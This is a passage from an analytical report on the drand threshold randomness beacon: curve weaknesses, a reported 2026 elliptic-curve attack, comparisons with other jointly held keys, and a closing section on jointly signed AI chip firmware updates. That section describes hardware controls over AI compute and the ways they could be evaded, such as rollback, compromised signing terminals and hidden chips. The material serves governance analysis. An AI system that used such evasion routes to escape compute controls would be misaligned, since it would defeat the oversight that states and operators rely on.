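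This record strongly supports having a steward. Randamu had a fix for the 2025 flaw within a day of the report. During the 2024 outage, the same team released two new versions within hours and helped individual members with their settings. Fifteen or twenty volunteers with no one in charge would have struggled to do either. The team was fixing its own mistakes, but any other author of software that complex would have made some too.

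The more serious weakness is that the League has only one such team, and every node runs the software it releases. A dishonest engineer at the steward, or one under pressure from a government, could try to hide code in an update that sends each node's share to an outsider. Public source code makes this harder, but the 2025 flaw remained in public code for eight months. States that distrust one another's servers would gain little from a threshold if they all installed one supplier's program without checking it.

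Members can protect themselves from a bad release by upgrading in batches. As long as fewer than t nodes have installed a new version, it cannot leak enough shares to sign, and the other members have time to examine it. But slow upgrades are dangerous when the release fixes a known flaw. Once Randamu published version 2.1.0, anyone could compare it with the previous version and find the flaw, and a single rogue member could have attacked the nodes that had not yet upgraded. To guard against both risks, a group needs people outside the steward who can review an urgent fix within hours. The League had at least one such person in 2025, at StorSwift, but it had no budget to pay him.

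## Changes that need a new public key, 2023 to 2026

A new release can correct a fault in drand's software, and a resharing can replace lost or stolen shares. Neither changes the group public key, so neither helps when the fault lies in what verifiers check. For example, the network may sign in a format that standard software rejects, or use a curve so weak that an attacker can compute the secret from the public key.

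Replacing a weak curve always requires a new key. Fixing a wrong signature format doesn't strictly require one, because the members could use their existing shares to make signatures in the right format. But programs built for the old format would reject those signatures, so their owners would have to update the programs anyway. Starting a second network under its own key lets the old network keep running while they do.

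### Fastnet and the wrong tag

The League launched fastnet on 1 March 2023, according to drand. It was unchained and published a value every three seconds instead of every 30. Its signatures were also half as long. The curve BLS12-381 has two groups of points, G1 and G2, and a point takes 48 bytes in G1 but 96 in G2. The League's main network has its public key in G1 and its signatures in G2. Fastnet swapped them, which saves money on a blockchain that stores or checks the signatures.

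The error arose when drand's developers moved the signatures to G1 but kept the domain separation tag for G2. Under the BLS standard, a program that hashes a message to a point also mixes in this tag, a fixed string that makes different schemes hash the same message to different points. The standard has one tag for G1 and another for G2.

Here H is the standard hash and H′ is fastnet's version. The members published σ = H′(m)^s, and drand's own programs tested whether e(σ, g) = e(H′(m), S). They all used the same wrong tag, so every check passed. A program written from the standard would have compared e(σ, g) with e(H(m), S) and rejected every genuine signature. The mistake didn't make forgery any easier, and many cryptographic libraries let a programmer set the tag by hand. The League could have documented the wrong tag and kept the network, but it chose to replace the network while it was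 still new.

The replacement, quicknet, has its own key and the correct tag. The League announced the change in July 2023, and quicknet produced its first round on 23 August. drand told fastnet's users to move by 31 October, so the two networks overlapped for almost ten weeks. But the League didn't declare quicknet ready for general use until October, which left cautious users about two weeks to move.

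Applications that only needed fresh random numbers could switch by changing the network they asked and the public key they stored. Time-locked messages were harder to move, because the old key is built into them. In simplified form, a sender who wants a message to open at round r picks a random number a, publishes g^a, and encrypts the message with

K = e(H′(r), S)^a

When the network signs round r, anyone can use the signature σ_r to compute the same decryption key K as e(σ_r, g^a), because both expressions equal e(H′(r), g)^(s·a). Quicknet has a different s, so its signature on any round can't decrypt a message locked to fastnet.

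Someone who still had the original text could encrypt it again for quicknet, but a sealed message handed out by someone who had kept no copy would stay encrypted after the shutdown, as Romailler had warned. Fastnet lasted only eight months, but the League had opened time-lock encryption on it for general use soon after the launch, so some people may have set messages to unlock years later.

### Filecoin changes networks

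Filecoin stayed on the League's main network until April 2024, eight months after quicknet's first round, and then moved to quicknet without ever using fastnet. The main network was not closing, so Filecoin could choose when to move.

All of a blockchain's nodes must switch at the same moment, because nodes that took their randomness from different networks would disagree about who had won the right to add a block. Filecoin's node software therefore contains a schedule that specifies which drand network applies from which block height. The developers added quicknet to the schedule and released it as part of a planned upgrade. The switch came about an hour after the upgrade's other changes took effect. Filecoin adds blocks every 30 seconds, so it uses only one quicknet round in ten.

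Almost five months later, at 17:25 UTC on 16 September 2024, Filecoin reported that many nodes had stopped following the chain because they could not verify the beacon. The developers of Lotus, the main program for running a Filecoin node, worked with drand's developers and found the cause by 18:39. A recent Lotus release had updated the library that checks BLS signatures, and the update made the check fail. Patches for both supported versions of Lotus were out by 19:43, and Filecoin recorded the incident as lasting two hours and 17 minutes.

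The beacon had not failed. The Lotus team patched Lotus, and the patched nodes then recovered without any change to drand. Both teams had to investigate because a bad signature and a faulty check both lead to the same failed test on a node.

Spare nodes do not protect against this kind of failure. Even with every League member online, many verifiers could still have failed because they shared a library, just as the members share drand. A check that accepted invalid signatures would have been worse, because nothing would have stopped working and nobody would have had a reason to investigate. Better testing might catch both kinds of error. Quicknet had published about 11 million signatures by then, and developers can test an updated library against all of them, along with some deliberately corrupted ones, before releasing it.

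### How a solved logarithm defeats the threshold

Fastnet's signatures were sound even though their format was wrong. A weak curve is a more serious problem, as the small group of powers of 2 modulo 23 can show. Three members hold the shares 10, 2 and 5, two of them must cooperate to sign, and the group public key is 13. An attacker who knows only the 13 can list the powers of 2:

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13

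The seventh is 13, so the secret is 7. The attacker did not need to contact a member, steal a share or know how many members there were. If the group had required all three members to sign, or had reshared its key every day, the public key would still be 13 and the attack would still take seven steps.

A real curve is protected only by the number of steps an attack takes. The groups in BLS12-381 have about 2^255 elements, and the best general methods take roughly the square root of that, or about 2^127 steps. A threshold scheme doesn't increase this number, because it protects the secret from the people and machines that hold shares, and anyone can still attack the public key.

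Nobody would notice an attack of this kind. Unlike an attacker using the 2025 flaw, someone who computes the logarithm can do it on their own computers, without leaving a trace on any node. The beacon's record would not show the attack either, because the attacker's early copy of a signature would be identical to the one the network publishes later.

Frequent resharing doesn't shorten the time available to an attacker, because it keeps the same public key. The main network's key has been public since July 2020. Closing a network doesn't end the exposure either. Fastnet has closed, but its public key is still available, and anyone who computed its discrete logarithm would recover the secret that the members promised to delete. They could then open messages that were supposed to stay locked permanently.

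### The mathematics published in October 2026

How many steps an attacker needs became an open question in late 2026. Researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Kiltz, published a new algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves at the end of October. A news item on the Czech site Root.cz by kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, gives its expected running time on a curve over a b-bit prime field as

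2^O(b / (log b)^(1/4))

The algorithm runs on ordinary computers. Earlier general methods took exponential time, about 2^128 steps for P-256, a standard curve that protects much of the web. The new one is subexponential, meaning its exponent grows more slowly than the field's size in bits. It builds on a result that OpenAI and Anthropic had each published that month, which disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are. A team at Zhejiang University followed with a version that uses no random choices, though it depends on a construction that OpenAI has not yet described.

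The effect on curves in use is hard to judge, because the divisor (log b)^(1/4) grows extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1.68 for a 256-bit field and doesn't reach 2 until the field has 65,536 bits. The letter O also hides a constant factor in the exponent. The table leaves out all smaller terms and shows what different constants would mean for P-256 and for two curves used with pairings:

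| Constant in the exponent | P-256 | BN254 | BLS12-381 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^152 | 2^151 | 2^223 |
| 0.7 | 2^107 | 2^106 | 2^156 |
| 0.5 | 2^76 | 2^76 | 2^111 |
| Earlier general methods | 2^128 | 2^127 | 2^127 |

With a constant of 1, the algorithm would be slower than existing methods. With a constant of 0.5, a government could probably break P-256 and BN254, but it could not break BLS12-381 because its field is larger. According to kjfriedo, none of the papers gives a concrete estimate of the computation needed to break P-256. Nobody has publicly recovered a private key.

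BN254 was already the weakest of the three. A pairing turns a logarithm problem on the curve into one in an ordinary finite field, where number field sieves work. Zellic's *BN254 security level*, from an earlier security review, estimates that improvements to these sieves had reduced the curve's strength to about 102 bits, and notes that Zcash, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, moved to BLS12-381 for this reason. Breaking the curve would then take about 2^102 steps, 67 million times fewer than 2^128, but a machine performing 10^18 steps a second would still need about 160,000 years.

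### What governments and laboratories withheld

On 2 December, the NSA's website carried a joint notice, without any mathematics, from three US bodies: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve.

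The agencies did not name the affected systems (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026). Eight companies supported the call for faster migration, including Cloudflare, a founding member of the League. The standards agency NIST added a short statement the next day, also without naming an algorithm. The privacy researcher Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026).

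On 5 December the laboratories described their part in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic released on 30 November. The laboratories are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

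This leaves the older public-key systems, chiefly RSA and elliptic curves, as the likely targets. kjfriedo sees a possible clue in the NSA's guidance, which keeps the curves P-384 and P-521 but not P-256. The clue is weak because the NSA had already replaced P-256 with P-384 for classified systems in 2015. Even if larger curves are safer, it is unclear whether BLS12-381 counts as one. Its field has 381 bits, close to P-384's, but its groups are only about as large as P-256's. It would therefore be strong against an attack whose difficulty depends on field size, but not against one whose difficulty depends on group size.

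### BN254, BLS12-381 and the argument over practicality

The Ethereum Foundation went further than the government on 6 December, when its researchers Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso warned people to treat BN254 as insecure, even against attackers without quantum computers. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reports that Drake thinks well-resourced adversaries could carry out an attack. The warning covers several privacy services and other applications that use BN254 for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a right to withdraw money without showing which deposit was theirs.

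The best-known of the services is Tornado Cash, whose pools held about $444 million. A single forged proof could empty them. Nobody can patch the contracts, because its developers made them unchangeable, so users can only withdraw their money. In the first three hours they withdrew about $7.4 million, less than 2% of the total.

Tornado Cash also shows that the number of key holders matters little once a curve fails. More than a thousand people contributed to the 2020 ceremony that set up its proofs, and the secret behind the proofs was safe from collusion if even one of them had deleted their contribution. But someone who can compute logarithms on BN254 can recover that secret without any participant's help.

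The same day, Buterin called BLS12-381 "no longer comfortably safe" and thought a government might be able to break it, according to *Buterin* (Halvorsen, 2026). He cited unverified "whisper networks" as his source. He also said Ethereum had reworked its plans around hash-based cryptography.

Others saw no sign of a practical attack. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption but still wanted businesses to migrate quickly. Halvorsen reports that nine Bitcoin developers said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack.

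The two sides disagree less than it appears. An attack that costs a government hundreds of millions of dollars per key would be neither immediate nor widespread, but it would still be practical against a key worth that much. The Bitcoin developers said they had only public information, so their statement isn't evidence about the withheld findings. The laboratories do have that information, and they have brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expense they would be unlikely to take on for a purely theoretical result.

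The case against BN254 is stronger than the case against BLS12-381. The 102-bit estimate is public, and the researchers Drake and Sanso advised people to move their money. An attack would still be out of anyone's reach on that estimate alone, so they presumably rely on something newer. The published evidence against BLS12-381 is an algorithm with an unknown constant. The rest is rumour, although it comes from someone well placed to hear it.

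### Which drand networks use which curve

The League's networks have used three curves:

| Network | First round | Curve | Interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 experiment | June 2019 | bn256 | 60 seconds | Abandoned in July 2020 |
| Main network | 22 July 2020 | BLS12-381 | 30 seconds | Filecoin's source until April 2024 |
| Fastnet | 1 March 2023 | BLS12-381 | 3 seconds | Users had to leave by 31 October 2023 |
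| Quicknet | 23 August 2023 | BLS12-381 | 3 seconds | Filecoin's source since April 2024 |
| Evmnet | 28 September 2024 | BN254 | 3 seconds | Built for Ethereum-style contracts |

The League stopped using the curve bn256 in 2020, partly for better security. In 2024 it returned to the same family of curves with BN254, so that Ethereum contracts could check the beacon at a reasonable price. Ethereum has had a cheap built-in pairing check for BN254 since 2017, but it did not add one for the stronger curve, BLS12-381, until May 2025.

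Evmnet is therefore the network most exposed to the risk described in the December warning. Someone who calculated its secret key from its public key could work out the result of every future draw in any lottery contract that uses it. The other networks would be unaffected, because the members created a separate secret for each one. Contracts can now check BLS12-381 signatures directly, so the League could close evmnet and send its users to quicknet. Contracts that nobody can change would have to stop relying on the beacon altogether.

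Leaving BLS12-381 would be harder, because Filecoin depends on it and the League has no network on a safer curve. The League's members also have unequal access to the facts, because some are in China and Switzerland and the US government is the only government that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they told.

### What could replace the curves

A larger pairing-friendly curve, such as BLS48-581, would leave drand's protocol almost unchanged and make every known attack require more computation. But it would still rely on the kind of mathematics now in doubt, and a large quantum computer could break it.

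The post-quantum standards fit a beacon poorly. A group can jointly produce signatures with ML-DSA, NIST's main signature standard, which is based on lattices, but the signers usually have to exchange several rounds of messages. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 48 for quicknet. A message can also have many valid ML-DSA signatures, so the signers could try several and publish the one whose hash they preferred. That would make a lottery unfair, though it would not matter for signing firmware. Hash-based signatures rest on the most conservative assumptions, but they lack the algebraic structure needed to combine partial signatures efficiently. The simplest arrangement is for each member to sign separately and for verifiers to count the signatures, but then every verifier has to store a list of members again.

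With any of these, the members would have to run a new ceremony, and users would have to learn the new public key from a source they trust. The members could sign the new key with the old one, but this would be safe only while the old curve is secure. Anyone who had already solved the discrete logarithm could use the old key to sign a false replacement, and verifiers could not tell it from the real one. The League's two previous moves took almost ten weeks of overlap for fastnet's users and eight months for Filecoin, and the old key was still safe both times.

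## Other joint keys that failed or lasted

Other groups that have held keys jointly have met many of the same problems as the League, a small group of volunteers who publish random numbers. Some of these groups had more money at stake, some had stricter procedures, and some held no ceremonies at all.

### An election nobody could open

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, elects its officers with an online voting system called Helios. Members encrypt their ballots with a joint public key, and trustees who each hold part of the private key decrypt the result together. The 2025 election had three trustees, and decryption required all three. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his private key, as Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. After a month of voting, the society could not find out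 who had won the seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*.

The society had a reason for requiring everyone. With three of three, no two trustees could secretly read individual votes. The price was that any one of them could make the result unreadable by accident. Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing the key and, separately, a 2% chance of being willing to collude:

| Rule | Chance that nobody can open the result | Chance that enough trustees would collude |
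|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% | 0.02³ = 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 3 · 0.02² · 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12% | 0.12% |

On 21 November 2025 the IACR voided the election and adopted the two-of-three rule (IACR 2025). On these figures, the new rule made a lost result about 50 times less likely and collusion about 150 times more likely. Some of Schneier's readers objected to the higher risk of collusion. The society's choice still looks right, because it had just lost a result and had no sign of collusion. It also promised the trustees a written procedure, replaced Yung, who had resigned as trustee, and scheduled a new vote with the same candidates from 21 November to 20 December.

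An election can be held again, but a signing group that loses too many shares can never use its key again. The League's founders chose a threshold of n − 2 in 2019, which let the group lose only two shares and still sign, while the cryptographers' setup did not allow for losing any.

### Nine keys and one company

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Its bridge held money that players had moved over from Ethereum, and any five of its nine validators could approve a withdrawal. The bridge used a multisignature, in which each validator signs separately with its own key and the receiving program counts the signatures, so nobody held a share of a common secret.

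Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, a community organization that had earlier let the company sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December 2021, but nobody revoked the permission. On 23 March 2022 an attacker who had broken into Sky Mavis used its four keys and then the old permission to get five signatures. Two withdrawals took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*. The total was worth about $600 million.

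The five-signature rule relied on the validators having separate owners. Suppose each validator had a 5% chance of falling to an attacker in a given year. If those risks were independent, the chance of losing five or more would be about 1 in 30,000. If one intrusion at Sky Mavis was enough to obtain all five signatures, the chance was 1 in 20. The League's members have also run several nodes each, though no member is known to have come as close to a threshold as Sky Mavis did.

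The company found out six days later, when a user complained of being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The delay shows the risk of relying on operators to notice an attack, as drand's maintainers chose to do after the 2025 flaw. But Ronin's thieves left every validator running, whereas an attacker using the drand flaw could not have left every node running.

A multisignature does make it easier to respond to a key theft. Unlike a threshold signature, it lets investigators see which keys signed and lets the operators remove a stolen key from the list.

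Sky Mavis said it would raise the requirement from five signatures to eight. With nine validators, withdrawals would then stop if any two were absent, and the company could veto any withdrawal with its own four keys. It later planned to expand to 100 validators, as The Block reported in *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022), but the expansion would help only if the validators had more owners.

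### Sixteen years of ceremonies at the DNS root

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Since 2010, digital signatures have protected its top level, the root zone. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates internet names, keeps the root's key signing key. About four times a year, it uses this key to sign a set of operational keys for the coming quarter. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, uses those keys for the daily signing.

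Unlike the League's key, the root key is stored whole. Copies are kept in hardware security modules at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and ICANN divides control over access to them. Each site has seven "cryptographic officers" from outside ICANN, three of whom normally have to attend a ceremony. They bring physical keys that open the deposit boxes holding the modules' credentials. Another seven people each keep a smart card, and any five of them can decrypt a backup of the root key if the modules fail.

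These 21 people come from 17 countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, a list kept by the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies. A Chinese holder has kept a recovery card since 2010, and a Russian officer served until 2023. Only four of the original 21 remain. Nineteen holders have left in 16 years, a little over one a year. One of them, Dan Kaminsky, died in 2021, and his successor as a recovery card holder took over in 2022. The five-of-seven rule allowed for such a gap.

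ICANN also checks for losses before it needs the cards. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires recovery holders to prove every year that they still have their cards, and to travel to a ceremony every five years to test or update them. Holders who retire must hand over their credentials in person. A smart card is much harder to copy than a file on a server, so this handover gives more assurance than a League member's promise to delete an old share.

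IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists 62 ceremonies up to August 2026, with dates and agendas for each. Auditors have examined ICANN's handling of the root key every year, and IANA (2026) reported the sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception. The League's public logs confirm two successful production resharings. The difference is partly due to money, since ICANN has paid staff and two dedicated buildings, while the League's members volunteer their time.

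#### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in California were upgrading the lock on a safe when the safe failed to open. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, by Kim Davies, who heads IANA, reports that drilling took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the attempt set off the lock's defences. Davies described the drilling as a worst case that his team had until then only considered.

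The ceremony took place four days late, but internet users noticed nothing because ICANN had scheduled it seven weeks before 1 April, when it needed the new signatures. A beacon that has to sign every three seconds has no room for such a delay.

Two months later, the pandemic kept officers from traveling to the April ceremony, and the existing signatures would expire at the end of June. ICANN's board saw a "high risk of widespread outages" if nobody could hold a ceremony (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*).

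Davies gave the DNS community several options, including one in which ICANN's staff would use three officers' credentials in their absence, after either receiving their box keys or drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) replied on the mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. ICANN used a version of it anyway. Four officers sent their box keys to different staff members and followed the ceremony by video. Seven people carried it out on site, and ICANN streamed it to the public. The ceremony covered nine months of signing instead of three, and the next one, in February 2021, covered another nine months.

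This was a reasonable response to an emergency, and nothing suggests that anyone misused the credentials. But for a time, one organization's staff held more than the three sets they needed. The officers can also refuse to bring their keys, but ICANN could drill the boxes open, since it owns the building, the boxes and the modules. The League's steward has no such way to reach a threshold.

Both sites are in the United States, so foreign officers need permission to enter the country, and the US government could in principle seize the modules. Davies wrote in 2020 that more locations would make ceremonies easier to hold but would cost more and give attackers more places to attack. Before the system began, the government had considered a more even arrangement, much closer to the League's. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from 2008, shows several organizations each holding a share of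 the root key, with some number of them signing together.

#### Replacing the root key

A DNS resolver is a server that looks up names for users, and every resolver that checks signatures stores the root's public key. If ICANN starts signing with a new key before a resolver has stored it, the resolver rejects everything, and its users lose access to most of the internet. ICANN has changed the key twice.

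| | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| New key created | October 2016 | April 2024 |
| Switch originally due | October 2017 | 2021 |
| Actual switch | October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
| Old key deleted | May to August 2019 | Due to begin in April 2027 |

ICANN called off the first switch on 27 September 2017, two weeks before it was due. Some resolvers had started to report which keys they trusted, and the reports suggested that many were not ready. In a talk to NOG.FI, a group of Finnish network operators, ICANN's Roy Arends blamed "noisy metrics", which implies that the reports were hard to interpret. Waiting was safer because ICANN could not tell how many users a switch would cut off. Verisign, which had supplied some of the data, supported the decision in CircleID (2017).

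The second key change was delayed by five years. ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) explains that ICANN had planned to change the key every three years, but the pandemic interrupted the ceremonies. ICANN created a replacement in April 2023, then abandoned it because the hardware modules that held it were nearing the end of their supported life. It had to buy new modules and create another key a year later. A key that cannot leave its hardware can become tied to one manufacturer's product.

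Resolvers can learn the new key automatically. ICANN adds it to the list of root keys and signs the list with the old key. A resolver that sees the new key there continuously for 30 days starts to trust it. The wait gives ICANN time to react if someone steals the old key and uses it to announce a false successor. ICANN published the second replacement key on 11 January 2025, so operators had 21 months to prepare, compared with almost ten weeks for users of the League's fastnet. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that sent reports had the new key.

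The switch went ahead on schedule. Four days later, ICANN declared it complete and said it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Until then, resolvers accept both keys, so a thief who stole either one could forge signatures.

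This pace suits routine replacement but is far too slow for an emergency. The root key uses RSA, one of the older systems that the warnings of December 2026 may concern. ICANN had already consulted on changing the algorithm. Its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarizes the 12 responses, which ranged from broad support to technical objections. ICANN plans to create its next key on 30 April 2027. If that key takes as long to enter service as the last one did, it will begin signing in October 2029.

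Davies has suggested keeping a standby key that resolvers already trust. ICANN could then switch within days if the main key were lost or stolen. A standby would be useless against a mathematical attack, though, unless it used a different kind of cryptography.

### Resharing without ceremonies

The Internet Computer is a blockchain network developed by the DFINITY Foundation and launched in 2021. It divides its machines into groups called subnets, each of which runs applications and has a threshold BLS key. The network doesn't use key ceremonies. An ordinary subnet has 13 nodes, run by different operators. It can withstand four faulty nodes, and nine must cooperate to sign. The subnet that governs the rest has about 40 nodes and needs roughly two-thirds of them to sign.

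The nodes reshare their key automatically every few hundred blocks, usually within minutes. Each dealer sends a single message with encrypted shares for all the nodes and a proof that the shares are correct, so the nodes don't need drand's rounds of complaints and replies. The messages go into the blockchain, so every node agrees on which dealers to count. Even at one resharing every half hour, a subnet that had run since the launch would have completed about 97,000 by December 2026.

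That record shows that machines can reshare routinely without supervision. Resharing so often leaves a thief only minutes to collect nine shares from the same epoch, though operators can still keep old shares, as they can in the League.

Automation doesn't replace a broken machine, however. A dead node still counts towards the 13 until someone proposes a substitute and holders of the network's token vote to approve it. Many holders have set their votes to follow DFINITY's. Token holders have also adopted limits on how many nodes in a subnet may share an owner or a country, while the League has not publicly adopted such limits.

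Subnets have occasionally stalled. When one does, the voters can approve a restart from the last state its nodes agreed on, with new machines if necessary. They can even give the subnet a new key, because users' software stores only the governing subnet's public key, and that subnet certifies the keys of the others. The DNS root is similar, with one long-lived key that signs shorter-lived ones. If the governing subnet stalled, no vote could take place, and its operators would have to coordinate by hand, much as the League's do.

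The voters' power is also the main drawback. League operators can refuse to deal shares to a group they don't accept, but Internet Computer nodes automatically deal shares to whichever machines the governance system has approved. Anyone who controlled the vote could therefore move a subnet's key to nodes they chose. All the nodes also run DFINITY's software, so a bad release could affect every subnet.

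### Causes of failure

The table sets these cases beside the League's. In none of them did the failure come from someone solving the mathematics behind a key.

| Cause | Where it occurred | Result | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost share | IACR, 2025 | Nobody could open the election result | A threshold below n, and yearly proof that holders still have their shares |
| Shared operator | Ronin, 2022 | Thieves took about $600 million | A limit on keys per organization, and prompt removal of old permissions |
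| Shared software | League, 2024 and 2025 | A test network stopped, and a later flaw exposed the production key | Upgrades in batches, and reviewers outside the steward |
| Coordination | DNS root, 2020; League, 2024 | ICANN's staff stood in for absent officers, and the League cancelled a resharing | Signing well before the deadline, spare holders, and automatic resharing |
| Slow change of key | DNS root, 2017 to 2026 | One switch came a year late and the next five years late | Publishing the new key early, and a standby key that verifiers already trust |

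## What joint signers of AI chip updates would have to do

The people who held the DNS root key and the cryptographers' election key all wanted those keys to work. States that jointly controlled AI chips might not always want that, and they would have to reach a new agreement for every update. As of December 2026, there is no treaty for joint control of AI chips and no international body that could hold the key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates cryptographic control of training runs by several parties as speculative and notes that "No prototype exists".

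### What researchers and governments have proposed

The most detailed plans are in three 2025 reports that the British research agency ARIA commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the design, flexHEG for short. A second processor, the guarantee processor, sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. In the strictest version, this processor enforces rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks.

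In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, the factory loads the public keys of several "approvers" into the guarantee processor. The approvers are major states or groups of states, and all of them must sign each change to the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes code for a looser rule, under which the processor accepts an update once it has counted valid signatures from k different authorized keys. Both versions are multisignatures, like the one on the Ronin bridge.

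None of these proposals specifies a threshold signature under one group public key. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) comes closest. It proposes a signed licence that limits how much computing an AI agent may use, and suggests that "a threshold among stakeholder representatives" could hold the signing key. But it is about public control of individual agents, not a treaty, and it doesn't choose a signature scheme.

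Other designs call for several signers but either leave the signing method open or suggest a multisignature. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) mentions "multisignature contracts". *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests that two-thirds of a set of regulators might sign each licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends requiring a quorum of signers to defend against key theft.

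The treaty drafts only imply shared control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would set up a council of the United States and China that acts by consensus. The council could disable chips remotely if it could not verify what they were doing, but the article granting this power doesn't set out how the two states would sign the command. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the two-member council. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a central authority, either a national regulator or a treaty body, issue licences. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four include kill switches and three include offline licensing, but the comparison has no category for joint signing.

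Governments have shown little interest so far. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes flexHEG as a concept that could give many parties control, but it doesn't commit any state to it. The debate in Washington is about smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

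The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that this was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported in November that Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence bill and would probably release the final text in December. The Act would help one country enforce its export controls, and no other state would hold a share of the signing key.

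### One update, from vendor to chip

Suppose the parties to a treaty hold shares of a signing key, and every AI chip contains the group public key. Then someone discovers a flaw in version 7 of the chips' firmware that lets owners run forbidden training jobs.

The vendor writes a fix and compiles it into a binary, version 8. It could refuse, perhaps on its government's orders, and few outsiders would know the chip well enough to write the fix instead. It could also show the parties harmless source code and compile the binary from different code.

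To catch this, each party compiles the source itself and compares the result's hash with that of the vendor's binary. The comparison works only if the same source always produces the same bytes, and the parties have to trust the compiler as well. Matching hashes show that the binary came from that source, but the source may still contain a backdoor that reviewers miss, as drand's reviewers missed the 2025 flaw.

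Inspection also shows each party how the chip's defences work. A party that finds another flaw can keep it secret, sign the update and exploit the flaw later. A party that wants to delay can say its reviewers need more time, and the others cannot disprove it.

Each government then decides whether to use its share, and its signing officer has to know what the device is signing. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a typical procedure for signing rules. The officer plugs a USB key into a terminal, the terminal computes the hash of the file, and a chip in the USB key signs whatever hash it receives. An intruder who controlled the terminal could display version 8 but send the chip the hash of a different file. The intruder would have to do this to t parties, which is much easier if they all use the same terminal software. A signing device with its own screen would let the officer compare the hash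 it received with one computed on another computer.

A coordinator who combines the parties' partial signatures could withhold the result, so the parties should also send their partial signatures to one another. A group of t parties, the number needed to sign, could also secretly sign a second update numbered version 8 that lifts the limits on their own chips, and a leaked copy would not show who had signed it.

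Finally, the chip hashes the binary, checks the signature and compares the version number with a counter that can only go up. If the counter is at 7, the chip rejects version 6, even though the parties once signed it. After installing version 8, the chip must raise the counter to 8, or its owner could go back to version 7 and exploit the flaw that version 8 fixed.

The counter doesn't block every flawed older version. If version 8 also turns out to have a flaw, the parties can sign version 9, but they cannot withdraw their signature on version 8. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* points out that a chip whose counter is still at 7 could install version 8 at any time.

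Owners may also decline to install an update. A chip can sign a report of its firmware version, which shows whether the chip is outdated, but only if its owner presents it for checking. Aarne and Petrie warn that an owner could claim some chips were lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre.

### How the work differs from running a beacon

| | Beacon | Chip updates |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A round number that the software calculates | Code that people have to judge |
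| Frequency | Every 3 or 30 seconds | Perhaps twice a year |
| Storage of shares | On servers that are always online | Possibly offline, in a safe |
| Time until members notice a dead share | Seconds | Up to six months, or longer |
| Harm from a bad signature | Some users lose money or a fair draw | Every chip with the key could stop or escape the rules |
| Gain from stalling | Usually none | Possibly a lead over rivals |

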